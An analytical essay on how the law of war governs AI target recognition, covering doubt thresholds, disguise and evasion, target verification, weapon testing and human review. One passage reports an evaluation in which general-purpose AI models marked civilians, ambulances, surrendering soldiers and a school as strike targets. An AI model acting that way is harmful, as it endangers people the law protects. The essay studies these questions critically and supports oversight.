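These rules allow an army to attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will probably die, if it takes all feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, that use a weapon or method that can't be directed at one, or that have effects that can't be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* treats this definition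 as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states.

When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) treats them as one, and Article 52(3) has a similar rule for buildings such as houses, schools and places of worship. Disguise creates such doubt because once some soldiers wear civilian clothes, a person in civilian clothes is a little more likely to be a soldier. The attacker then has to decide what to do with that information.

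### How much doubt rules out an attack

Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt, and attackers nearly always have some. Loren Voss wrote in Lawfare in 2023 that no authority or scholar takes this view. The dispute is over how much doubt should rule out an attack.

The US Department of Defense used to deny in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, and objected that one would demand more certainty than war allows. In July 2023, it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts called the presumption a "misnomer" in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, while Articles of War's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) defends it as a vital rule.

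Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, welcomed the revision in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). He points out that the manual still allows an attack despite some doubt, if the commander decides in good faith and takes feasible precautions to verify the target. Other authorities word the standard differently. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia prohibited attacks where it is not reasonable to believe that the target is a combatant. British doctrine uses the phrase "substantial doubt", and US rules have required "reasonable certainty" in Iraq and "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. Engineers can't program any of these standards as worded.

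Schmitt rejects the idea of a single fixed threshold. In his view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. He does not put this as a formula, but a simple one shows where it leads. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a lawful target, *V* the value of the attack if so, and *H* the harm done if the person is a civilian. On balance the attack is worthwhile if

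*pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H*/(*V* + *H*)

If killing a civilian counts nine times as heavily as killing a soldier, the attacker must be more than 90 percent sure that the target is a soldier. But if the target would be a senior commander whose death counts four times as heavily as the civilian's, anything above 20 percent is enough, so this weighing would allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. The *Galić* test rules this out, since nobody can reasonably believe that someone who is probably a civilian is a combatant. Schmitt and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the presumption of civilian status should hold whenever most of the evidence supports it or the officer is not "fairly confident". The best reading is therefore that the attacker must always be more than 50 percent sure, and surer still as the harm from a mistake rises.

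The score from a recognition system does not measure this kind of certainty. In the earlier crowd of 1,000 people, ten of them soldiers, fewer than a third of the system's reports were correct. Nobody could lawfully attack on such a report alone. For nine in ten reports to be correct in that crowd, the system would have to flag about one civilian in 1,000 instead of one in 50. The original setting would be adequate over a trench full of soldiers. A threshold that is lawful in one place may therefore be unlawful in another. Evasion makes each remaining report less reliable just when people are most tempted to lower the threshold.

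Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, give a civilian example of a badly chosen threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of the US Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the group had set the confidence threshold at 80 percent instead of the 95 percent Amazon recommended for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no publicly available figure for the threshold any army uses in battle, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt armies accept.

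### The argument that software cannot distinguish

In 2020 the legal scholar Elliot Winter concluded that the autonomous weapons of the time were incompatible with the principle of distinction. Some critics go further and doubt that any such weapon could comply. Evasion seems to strengthen their case:

1. Whether an army may attack a person depends on that person's status and conduct.
2. Software works only from appearance.
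3. Opponents can change their appearance.
4. Software therefore cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a reply to the critics in the *Texas National Security Review*, Wood (2026) argues that they misread the rule and ignore how armies use these weapons. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, lists Winter among the critics.

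Status and conduct decide whom an army may attack, but an attacker is legally judged on the information reasonably available at the time. American military lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. The rules themselves also rely on appearance, since combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians and a person who surrenders must "clearly" express the intention to do so. The law therefore requires a reasonable judgement about status, and clothing is legitimate evidence for it.

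Software can identify targets by more than their appearance. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, and a missile defence system relies on speed and heading. These characteristics are hard to fake, and a radar crew that switches off to avoid the missile loses the use of its radar. Software can also detect conduct, such as a person firing a weapon. Neither software nor a human sentry can observe what someone intends.

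Human soldiers judge by appearance too. In Schmitt's example, a person near a road with digging tools might be about to bury a bomb or on the way to work. A soldier sees the same things a camera does, but can also shout a question, ask a local, or notice that the person has put out traffic cones. A system trained to sort people into two categories has no such options unless its designers let it refer doubtful cases to a person.

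An enemy soldier who hides from a detector or passes for a farmer makes the weapon hold its fire, and missing an enemy does not violate distinction. Such evasion mostly makes the weapon less useful, without making it unlawful. The exception is deception that makes harmless people look like targets, such as the patterned bags at the market.

So the conclusion doesn't follow. Human soldiers can be fooled too, and the same reasoning would prove that they can't distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Wood adds that the law regulates attacks, and regulates weapons only through how people use them. An army may drop a bomb on a tank factory even though the bomb can't distinguish at all. An autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistake a tractor for a tank, which is a reason not to release it over farmland.

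Winter's conclusion is about the technology of 2020, so even if it was right then, it could be wrong about a later weapon. Wood cites Winter's article to support his statement that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. The two seem to disagree more about harder cases, such as surrender, wounds and wars without uniforms.

### The cleaner with the mop

Wood tests his position on a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside the soldiers. He assumes the building is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacking army has a bomb that would kill everyone inside, and a small armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less reliably. He expects the drone to kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is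 lawful and the army must prefer it to the bomb, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose the means that minimise harm to civilians.

One could object that the bomb kills the cleaner because he is near the target, while the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre. He says the drone is not an agent and can't attack anyone, but only carries out a process that the commander started.

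This is a good answer for a building that the army could lawfully have destroyed with everyone in it. It is weaker if a commander sends the drone into a residential street to kill whichever people the software classes as fighters. No building there is a target, so the attack must be directed at individuals, and ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks* uses the phrase "specific military objective (or person)". If the commander calls the whole street the target, the attack resembles a kind of bombardment that Article 51(5)(a) forbids, in which an army treats separate military objectives in a town as one. Wood calls his own argument controversial and notes that some scholars, and the International Criminal Court, would consider even the bomb a breach, because the civilian deaths are certain.

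For wars against fighters without uniforms, Wood proposes a more cautious rule, under which autonomous weapons would treat people as civilians until they clearly took part in the fighting, for instance by pointing a gun at soldiers. Such a weapon would ignore a man with a rifle under his coat. Wood accepts that it would also miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone. His defence of autonomous weapons therefore suits an army that can tolerate missed targets, and gives little support to one that broadens its target signatures to miss fewer.

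Wood also hopes that these weapons will make war less bloody, but the record of AI targeting so far gives little support to that hope. Shabibi examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. That software advised people and did not fire by itself, so the comparison with Wood's drone is indirect.

### Why a name does not settle the matter

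Face recognition might help against disguise, since clothes are easier to change than a face. According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, armies do not yet appear to use it widely for targeting, but the US Department of Defense had bought face recognition software for small drones by early 2023. They separate its use against combatants from its use against civilians who take a direct part in hostilities.

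If the person is a serving soldier in a regular army, a correct match nearly settles whether he may be attacked, because his status normally makes him a lawful target. The list must still be up to date, because a soldier who has left the army is a civilian again.

A civilian who sometimes fights loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people, causes that harm directly, and is done to support one side against the other. Travelling to and from the act counts as part of it. The guidance also discusses the man who is "a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night". Members of an armed group whose continuing role is to fight don't regain protection between operations.

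Suppose a camera correctly recognises the same man on five occasions. The table shows how the ICRC's approach would treat him, depending on what kind of fighter he is.

| Where the camera finds him | Civilian who sometimes fights | Armed group member whose role is to fight |
|---|---|---|
| On his way to lay a roadside bomb | May be attacked | May be attacked |
| Laying the bomb | May be attacked | May be attacked |
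| On his way home afterwards | May be attacked | May be attacked |
| In his field the next day | Protected | May be attacked |
| Unconscious from a wound | Protected | Protected |

The man's face is the same in every row and column, so better face recognition would not tell them apart. The United States rejects what it calls a "revolving door" of protection for people who fight repeatedly, and would allow attacks on some men whom the ICRC would protect while they are in their fields. Under either view, the army needs to know what the man does, and if it isn't sure he belongs in the right-hand column, the rule on doubt puts him in the left-hand one.

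That knowledge comes from informants, intercepted calls and past sightings. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025), a commander's certainty about who a target is, and why the target matters, almost always rests on intelligence analysis. In Mosab Abu Toha's case, apparently the face match was right but the information behind it was wrong. A system such as Lavender has the same weakness, because a high score measures how closely a person resembles known militants, not what that person is doing now.

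With part-time fighters, a system that detects conduct may be more useful than one that recognises faces, because footage of someone firing a mortar is evidence of direct participation even if the person's name is unknown. Rosenzweig and Pacholska conclude that face recognition has clear military benefits but could worsen targeting practices that already stretch the law.

### Surrender and wounds

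A soldier who raises his hands is still a member of the enemy's forces, so a system that labelled him "enemy soldier" a minute earlier was right. But the opposing army may no longer attack him. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. What the camera shows now must therefore override the earlier label. If software classified him once and then only tracked him, an attack based on that label would be unlawful even though the label was correct.

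Some critics say that a machine can't respect surrender because it can't understand intentions. Wood answers that the law doesn't require anyone to understand intentions, since the person surrendering has to make theirs clear. The accepted signals are physical, such as putting down weapons and raising the hands, or showing a white flag. An aircraft can surrender by waggling its wings. According to their makers or reporters, some South Korean sentry systems could long ago demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it.

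Surrender signals are useful only if the system is designed to detect them. A person detector draws the same box around a man with his hands up as around a man with a rifle. Camouflage can add to the problem, because a cape that hides a soldier's body heat could also hide his raised arms from a thermal camera. He may have to throw off the cape to surrender, and he may not know that a drone is overhead.

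False surrender, which is perfidy if it leads to killing or capture, gives soldiers a reason to be suspicious, as the troops in Shejaiya were of the white cloth. The case for suspicion is weaker when the weapon has no crew nearby, because believing a false surrender then risks the loss of a target or a drone rather than a soldier's life. An army could therefore program its drones to respect every raised hand and accept being fooled sometimes.

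Mistakes about surrender are also hard to prove. After a reported Ukrainian test of autonomous drones, Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that it was exceedingly difficult to check whether an attack complied with the law. If a soldier is killed after raising his hands and no one else saw him do it, an investigator needs the drone's video, which may not have been saved.

Wounds are less clear because the test in Article 41 is whether they leave a person incapable of defending himself. A badly injured man who keeps shooting remains a target, and one who lies still may be aiming, hiding or unconscious. Wood argues that the duty depends on what the attacker can know. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear the wounded, while the pilot of a fast jet can't, and so need not meet the same standard.

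Taken alone, that principle would give armies a reason to use worse cameras. Wood limits it with Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He infers that every autonomous weapon needs some ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless the army uses it in a way that can't kill people it has already wounded, such as a single strike. A drone hovering a few metres above a trench also gives its operator a much better view than a jet pilot has, so its user should have to meet a standard closer to the infantry's.

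AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* describes wounded Russian soldiers, some on crutches or in wheelchairs, whom commanders have sent back into combat, reportedly in some cases to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions. A model that learned to treat crutches as a sign of protected status would spare some attackers. A model trained on footage of these assaults might learn to associate crutches with attackers and flag injured men whom their comrades are trying to evacuate.

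### General models and drone images

In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether general-purpose models would pick out targets. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. The researchers placed almost 200 camera views in the scene and asked models to mark targets in images from attack, bomber and observer drones. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

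The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets, even when no disguise was involved. A model that marks an ambulance either fails to recognise it or doesn't apply the rule that protects it, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

In another exercise, models surveyed an area and reported whether they could see people. When they reported people, a strike followed, and the models then received pictures of the aftermath. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote in its reasoning that an image "looks like a scene with casualties", then reported a human below. The report was accurate, but the category "human" includes both attacking soldiers and dying ones.

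The researchers also used real satellite pictures of Minab, taken before the strike on the school there. When asked directly, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of 32 trials, and three OpenAI models never did. A model that declines a task also leaves the school unmarked, so the OpenAI models may have refused the task rather than recognized the school better.

Vals AI did not measure accuracy in a deployed weapon or compliance with the law of war, and most of the drone pictures were synthetic. It also considered general models too slow, and too demanding for a drone's onboard computer, to choose targets live. The results are therefore weak evidence about software that an army has built and tested for targeting. They are better evidence against using general models to label large amounts of battlefield video and then training a targeting system on the labels, which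 EconoTimes reports the company is concerned someone could do. If the labels mark ambulances as targets, the new system would learn to do the same, and a test against those labels would count its mistakes as correct.

### When a broad signature becomes an indiscriminate attack

No article of the Protocol mentions target signatures, but its ban on indiscriminate attacks limits how broad they can be. Whether a signature distinguishes military objectives from civilian objects depends on where the weapon is used. Releasing a weapon that targets any "heavy tracked vehicle" may be lawful on a front line without farms but indiscriminate in a district where farmers are ploughing with tracked tractors.

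The invented town with 100 fighters and 900 civilians shows how a response to evasion can break the law. After the fighters hid their rifles, 83 percent of the people the narrow signature flagged were still fighters, which might satisfy "reasonable certainty" for an important target but hardly "near certainty". The broad signature lowered the figure to 50 percent, so the attacker can't reasonably believe that any given person it flags is a combatant. Attacking people on that signature alone would be unlawful, and if the commander knew the odds, a court might well treat this as an attack on civilians rather than carelessness.

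The same broad signature could still be a lawful reason to look more closely, because checking the flagged people with a second, independent sensor raised the share of fighters back to 90 percent.

A target list may still look accurate on average after an army lowers its threshold for adding people, which can hide a breach of the rule on doubt. That rule applies to each person, so the army has to assess how likely the newly added people are to be fighters. It may not use the accuracy of the rest of the list to justify attacking them.

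High average accuracy doesn't make every attack lawful either. In the hypothetical part of the kill zone, a rule of attacking anyone who moves picks a lawful target 99 times in 100. An attack may be reasonable where the camera shows only a faint warm shape. But if it shows an old woman carrying water, the attacker can no longer be 99 percent certain that she is a lawful target, and the average can't justify ignoring the image. The rule becomes indiscriminate when the army uses it as a reason not to check the images it has.

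A harder question is whether successful disguise lowers the standard. The ICRC's guidance, which Schmitt quotes with approval, says the required certainty must reflect what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. An army could argue that when the enemy dresses as civilians, less certainty is achievable, so less is required. This has some force for soldiers at a checkpoint who have seconds to decide whether to fire on a car speeding towards them and may die if they wait. It has much less for a drone crew watching a man on a bicycle from several kilometres away. The crew can keep watching, and if it still can't tell who he is, Article 50 requires it to treat him as a civilian.

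## The duty to verify targets when evasion is expected

A drone crew that can't tell whether a cyclist is a soldier usually has time to find out more. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I governs how much more it must find out. The article requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and sets stricter duties for attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Anyone able to stop the attack must cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

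Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal working paper from the University of Exeter, explains why the law requires attackers to do what is "feasible" to verify their targets. One ICRC draft would have obliged them to "ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain objected that such an absolute duty was unrealistic. "Feasible" was the compromise, and states take it to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still kills a civilian by mistake has therefore not broken this rule.

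At the drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari rejects that view and cites the British military manual, under which responsibility ranges from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who has some discretion over the attack and opens fire on his own initiative. By that test, an analyst who can reject a name that software proposes shares the duty to verify it.

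The duty also lasts until the attack takes place. The British manual requires armies to keep reviewing their target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say that an approved target list does not fulfil the duty.

### How expected evasion changes what is feasible

Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay, extra analysts, danger to its own troops or targets that escape. Most rules of war allow no such comparison. For example, an army can't justify deliberate attacks on civilian objects by arguing that stopping them would be too great a burden.

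He gives the example of a precaution that halves a system's false positives. If 20 of every 100 people the system flags are civilians, the precaution spares ten of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it spares one for every 200 people flagged. The law may therefore require the precaution for the less accurate system but not for the more accurate one, even if it causes the same delay for both.

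Evasion can change the result of this comparison. In the invented town, the narrow signature flagged 90 fighters and nine civilians before the fighters hid their rifles. Afterwards, it flagged 45 fighters and nine civilians. The army can now protect the same nine civilians by checking 54 people instead of 99, so it has less excuse for skipping the check. If the army adopts the broad signature, 90 civilians are at risk, and the benefit of checking is ten times as large.

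An army can foresee that some target labels will be wrong even without proof that evasion has succeeded. It has reason to expect errors if its opponents have worn thermal capes for a year, or if its own soldiers use the same tricks.

But a second check helps only if the trick that fooled the first one doesn't fool it too. Suppose the army checks the 90 fighters and 90 civilians whom the broad signature flagged. The odds that a confirmed person is a fighter are

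odds before the check × P(confirmed | flagged fighter) / P(confirmed | flagged civilian)

The table shows three checks that all confirm 90 percent of the fighters.

| Second check | Fighters confirmed | Civilians confirmed | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first (confirms 10% of the civilians) | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Partly fooled in the same way (confirms 60%) | 81 | 54 | 60% |
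| Fooled in the same way (confirms 90%) | 81 | 81 | 50% |

The check in the bottom row takes up analysts' time without changing the probability that a confirmed name is correct. An officer who saw two systems agree might still feel more confident.

According to Sari, the Danish military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare directs attackers to consider possible enemy disinformation. Two cameras that both react to clothing count as one source for this purpose, as do two reports from the same informant. An intercepted order to the man in the video is much better evidence because he can't alter it by changing his clothes.

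Article 57 doesn't require an independent check when none is feasible. The rule on doubt still applies, however, and the army must hold its fire if it can't reach the required certainty.

### Two men in red jackets

Wolf divides verification into stages, because a mistake at any of them can lead to an attack on a civilian. In a hypothetical case, an armed group's ammunition carriers start wearing the red jackets of a local delivery company. One of them, a full member of the group's fighting wing, carries mortar fuses in a food bag. A real courier of about the same age rides through the same streets and delivers to some of the same houses. The army's decision-support system scores people from phone records and drone video, and a separate program finds them again later.

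| Stage | What the army decides | Mistake that endangers the courier | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which group of people it may attack | It counts anyone who brings the group supplies, including food | Limit the group to members whose role is to fight |
| Method of classification | Whether software or people will sort individuals | It uses software that confuses many couriers with carriers | Have analysts sort these cases by hand |
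| Features | What marks a carrier | It uses red jackets, night rides and stops at certain houses | Add something that a real courier doesn't do, such as collecting from an ammunition store |
| Classification | Whether this man has those features | The software misreads the video and the reviewer agrees | Have the reviewer check something the software hasn't used |
| Identification and location | Whether the man on the screen is the man on the list | The program follows a phone that the courier has borrowed | Confirm the man's face before the attack |

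If the army makes a mistake about the fighter, he escapes and the army has broken no rule. But a mistake at any stage can kill the courier, and care at one stage may not make up for carelessness at another. Wolf cites the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999 after mistaking it for another building. He reasons that a duty to verify only that the intended target is lawful would be worth little, since an army could carefully establish that a factory was a military objective and then bomb a similar factory from too high up to tell them apart.

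Disguise mostly causes problems when the army picks the features used to recognize targets. Wolf distinguishes the facts that make a person a lawful target from proxy features, which only tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a proxy, since a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, not because of what he wears. It is a very reliable proxy when both armies make their soldiers wear uniforms. Against fighters who blend in, an army may have to combine many weak proxies.

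In Wolf's illustration, someone with all ten of the features a system uses has a 90 percent probability of being a target, while someone with nine might have an 80 or 75 percent probability. A feature that points the other way can reduce the figure drastically. Wolf also gives the example of a person with nine features and a 90 percent probability of being a target, which drops to 0.1 percent if the person turns out to be a woman. The fighter in the red jacket can exploit both effects. He can lose an incriminating feature by keeping the same phone for longer, and he gains an exonerating one by appearing to have a delivery job. If the army stops treating delivery work as a sign of innocence, the real courier loses that protection.

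Requiring a full match doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss many targets. Wolf supposes that people with every feature the system looks for are targets 99 percent of the time, but that only half of all targets have every feature. A commander who wants to identify the other half must accept partial matches, which will include more civilians. The choice of threshold is therefore a precaution, and the commander must justify it by weighing missed targets against misidentified civilians.

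According to Wolf, an army must first measure how often the features it uses to identify targets produce false positives. If it did this before the fighters put on red jackets, it has to do it again.

### What an autonomous weapon has to verify

Wolf wrote about systems that leave the final decision to a person. Sari considers weapons that find and select targets themselves, and he divides verification into four tasks. A person or machine must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is in a category that the law allows armies to attack, and confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. He calls the last task individuation.

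Sari applies this to two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air defences and dives onto a match. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can learn to recognise types of target by camera. In normal use the pilot assigns each bomb its target, but he considers a more autonomous version that searches an area for several types of target and chooses among them.

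| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | People decide before launch that enemy air-defence radars are targets | People decide before launch, for example on mobile air defences and self-propelled guns |
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library, and the weapon listens for signals | People define the target types, and the weapon searches with its camera |
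| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares the signal with its library, to a level of confidence people have set | The weapon compares the image with learned features, to a level of confidence people have set |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms one transmitter and strikes at once | The weapon ranks what it finds, picks one object and tracks it until impact |

To evade the Harpy, as with an anti-radiation missile, a crew has to switch off its radar. The bomb identifies targets by visual features it has learned to associate with them, so nets, paint and dummy guns could all mislead it. Sari adds that if a weapon can adjust its own target features, it becomes harder to distinguish applying a legal category from redefining one. A weapon that kept learning from disguised targets could broaden the range of objects it recognizes as targets after launch.

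Sari's main conclusion is that the duty to verify targets can't end when the user activates a Harpy. The duty applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit, and nobody knows at activation which object that will be. A finding that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object in front of the camera is a launcher and not a lorry. The duties that depend on verification, such as weighing the expected harm to civilians, can't end at activation either, because nobody can estimate that harm without knowing where the target is.

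He sees three ways to meet these duties after launch. The weapon can send what it senses to a person, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, which almost nobody thinks current systems can do. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful. An opponent who knew a weapon was set to break off this way could fake the presence of civilians, as with the pattern on the roof of the arms depot.

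The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments, so when they activate a weapon they must assess every strike it could carry out in the whole area and period of its use. Sari objects that nobody can single out a target before the weapon has found it, so a ban on delegating legal assessments would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept.

His objection is logically sound, but it matters less in practice where there is nothing the weapon could mistake for its target. If the only radars in a stretch of sea belong to enemy warships, a person can judge in advance that any match will be lawful. Evasion makes this judgement less reliable, because the opponent can change which objects match after the weapon is launched. The ICRC requires users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes, which would mean smaller areas and shorter flights. On Sari's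 approach, the army would have to show that the weapon can verify targets well enough despite the tricks. Under either approach, the army needs evidence of how the weapon performs against an opponent who is trying to fool it.

Wolf and Sari agree that verification takes place in stages and that military disadvantages count. They differ in emphasis and, on one point, in substance. Wolf extends the duty to the design of the system, so an army that chose the red jacket as a feature when a better one was feasible would already have failed in its duty. Sari concentrates on the moment before impact and treats the earlier work as necessary but never sufficient. Applying both accounts would protect the courier better than applying either alone.

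Wolf and Sari's substantive disagreement is about the role of people in verifying targets. Wolf concludes that the human operator remains central, for legal and ethical reasons. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for humans, and would let a machine do all of it if the machine meets the required standard and its military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. But he says the law requires human involvement if people could feasibly do the task with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. Adversarial patterns are designed to fool software but not people, so even on Sari's view, an army that expects them has a strong reason to keep a person involved. That reason is weaker against a fighter in a delivery jacket, who would fool people too.

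### Testing against opponents who adapt

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own rules. An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review, but it is less clear whether a decision-support system does, because it applies no force itself. Wolf describes classifying targets by proxy features as a method of warfare, which would bring at least some decision-support systems under Article 36.

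A review that assumes targets won't try to evade recognition would have little value against an enemy that hides. Sari cites the January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires realistic tests to show that a system works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If a system can't complete an attack as its commander and operators intended, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

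The directive separates autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or groups of targets an operator has selected. Most semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approval, so the meaning of "selected" can determine whether a weapon needs it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update and that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

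In laboratory tests, clothes designed to fool an undefended detector seldom fooled an adversarially trained one, but clothes designed to fool the trained detector did so in most frames. Testing with only the first kind would have made the trained detector look safe. Testers should therefore be free to study the system and try again after each improvement to it, as the Marines did on a small scale with their cardboard box.

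The tests must also measure false positives, and that takes many people. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives among *n* independent civilians is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that a system falsely reports fewer than one in 1,000 civilians needs to see about 3,000 civilians in a row without a false report. A system with a rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing that test. In the crowd of 1,000 people with ten soldiers, the system needed a false-report rate of about one in 1,000 for nine in ten of its reports to be correct.

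Tests of target recognition software should include the civilians whom a disguised fighter would imitate. A system could pass a test on 3,000 office workers and still flag every courier as a target. Whenever developers retrain the software on a new disguise, they should test it again on civilians who dress that way.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A system that passed its review can fail a month later because the opponent has changed clothes. The army should therefore look for signs of failure while it uses the system. The list of people the system flags is the least informative place to look for evasion, though it is the most obvious. The Israeli officers who reportedly checked Lavender's accuracy sampled only people it had flagged.

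An army could check for evasion by closely observing a random sample of the people its system didn't flag. In the invented town, the narrow signature missed ten fighters among 901 unflagged people before the fighters hid their rifles, or about 1 percent. Afterwards it missed 55 among 946, or nearly 6 percent. Analysts who observed 100 unflagged people would on average find one fighter before the change and six after it. This would take them away from other work, but the army could learn that the fighters were hiding and had not left town, which it could not learn from the falling number of flags.

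The army will then decide better what to do if it has set the conditions in advance. It could stop using the system in one district, go back to the slower human method, or require an independent check of every report. American policy on military AI asks for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a system changes. Retesting is difficult if programmers release new software every week. A workable minimum would be a permanent test, which every update must pass, using images of civilians who resemble disguised fighters. The army would add images to it after each mistake.

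Article 57 requires an attack to stop once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An army that has switched off a drone's video link can't learn this in time. Whether it must keep the link on depends on what is feasible, since the enemy may be jamming the radio.

### Human reviewers with little time

Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. The reviewer can look at the same data as the software and judge whether its proposal seems right, or can check information the software hasn't used. He doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time that military operations allow. He also notes that reviewers make mistakes and will reject some real targets.

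The clearest case from war involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire with or without an operator's decision. In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and people had approved the launch. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The software's criteria were based on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. Training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery had also sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and received no reply.

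Nobody was disguised, but the case involved most of the problems this section describes. The target signature was broad, the independent check produced no useful answer, and a human decision made in a minute added very little. It is one incident, and the crew believed a missile was coming straight at them, a threat that an analyst reviewing names in an office does not face.

In a controlled experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed about 97 percent of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The participants were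 students, not soldiers, and the experiment did not vary the time available, so it is evidence of automation bias in general but doesn't measure the effect of haste.

A better experiment would give trained analysts the same set of mistaken targets, with some analysts allowed 20 seconds per target and others 20 minutes. It would also include disguised fighters and civilians who resemble them. Armies could run such tests on their own staff. Without the results, a commander who counts human review as a precaution can only guess how much it protects civilians.

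More time would not help every reviewer. If the software and the analyst both have only the drone video, 20 minutes of watching still shows only a person in a red jacket. Warnings about disguise could even make the review worse, because an analyst who has heard that fighters dress as couriers may take the jacket as confirmation that the wearer is a fighter. So a reviewer may do better with one new piece of information and a minute to use it than with an hour and no new information.

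### Limits on what a system may target

Verifying targets is hard when the enemy adapts, so one answer is to limit what the systems may be set to recognise. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, and restrict where, for how long and in what situations they may be used.

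Evasion strengthens the case for a rule against using autonomous weapons to target people. A tank is a lawful target wherever it stands, and few civilian objects look like one from all sides. A person can become a lawful target or stop being one without any visible change, and can put on someone else's clothes in a minute. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also stop autonomous weapons from attacking the delivery vans and fuel tankers that armies use to disguise their supplies, since these are military only because of how armies use them.

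The ban faces serious objections. It would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking soldiers in a trench with no civilians for miles, even though the weapon may endanger fewer civilians than artillery would. Soldiers could also avoid the permitted weapons by getting out of their vehicles and walking. More importantly, the ban covers only weapons that select their own targets. A decision-support system could still propose people for attack based on a very broad signature, and most of the documented concerns about Gaza involve such systems.

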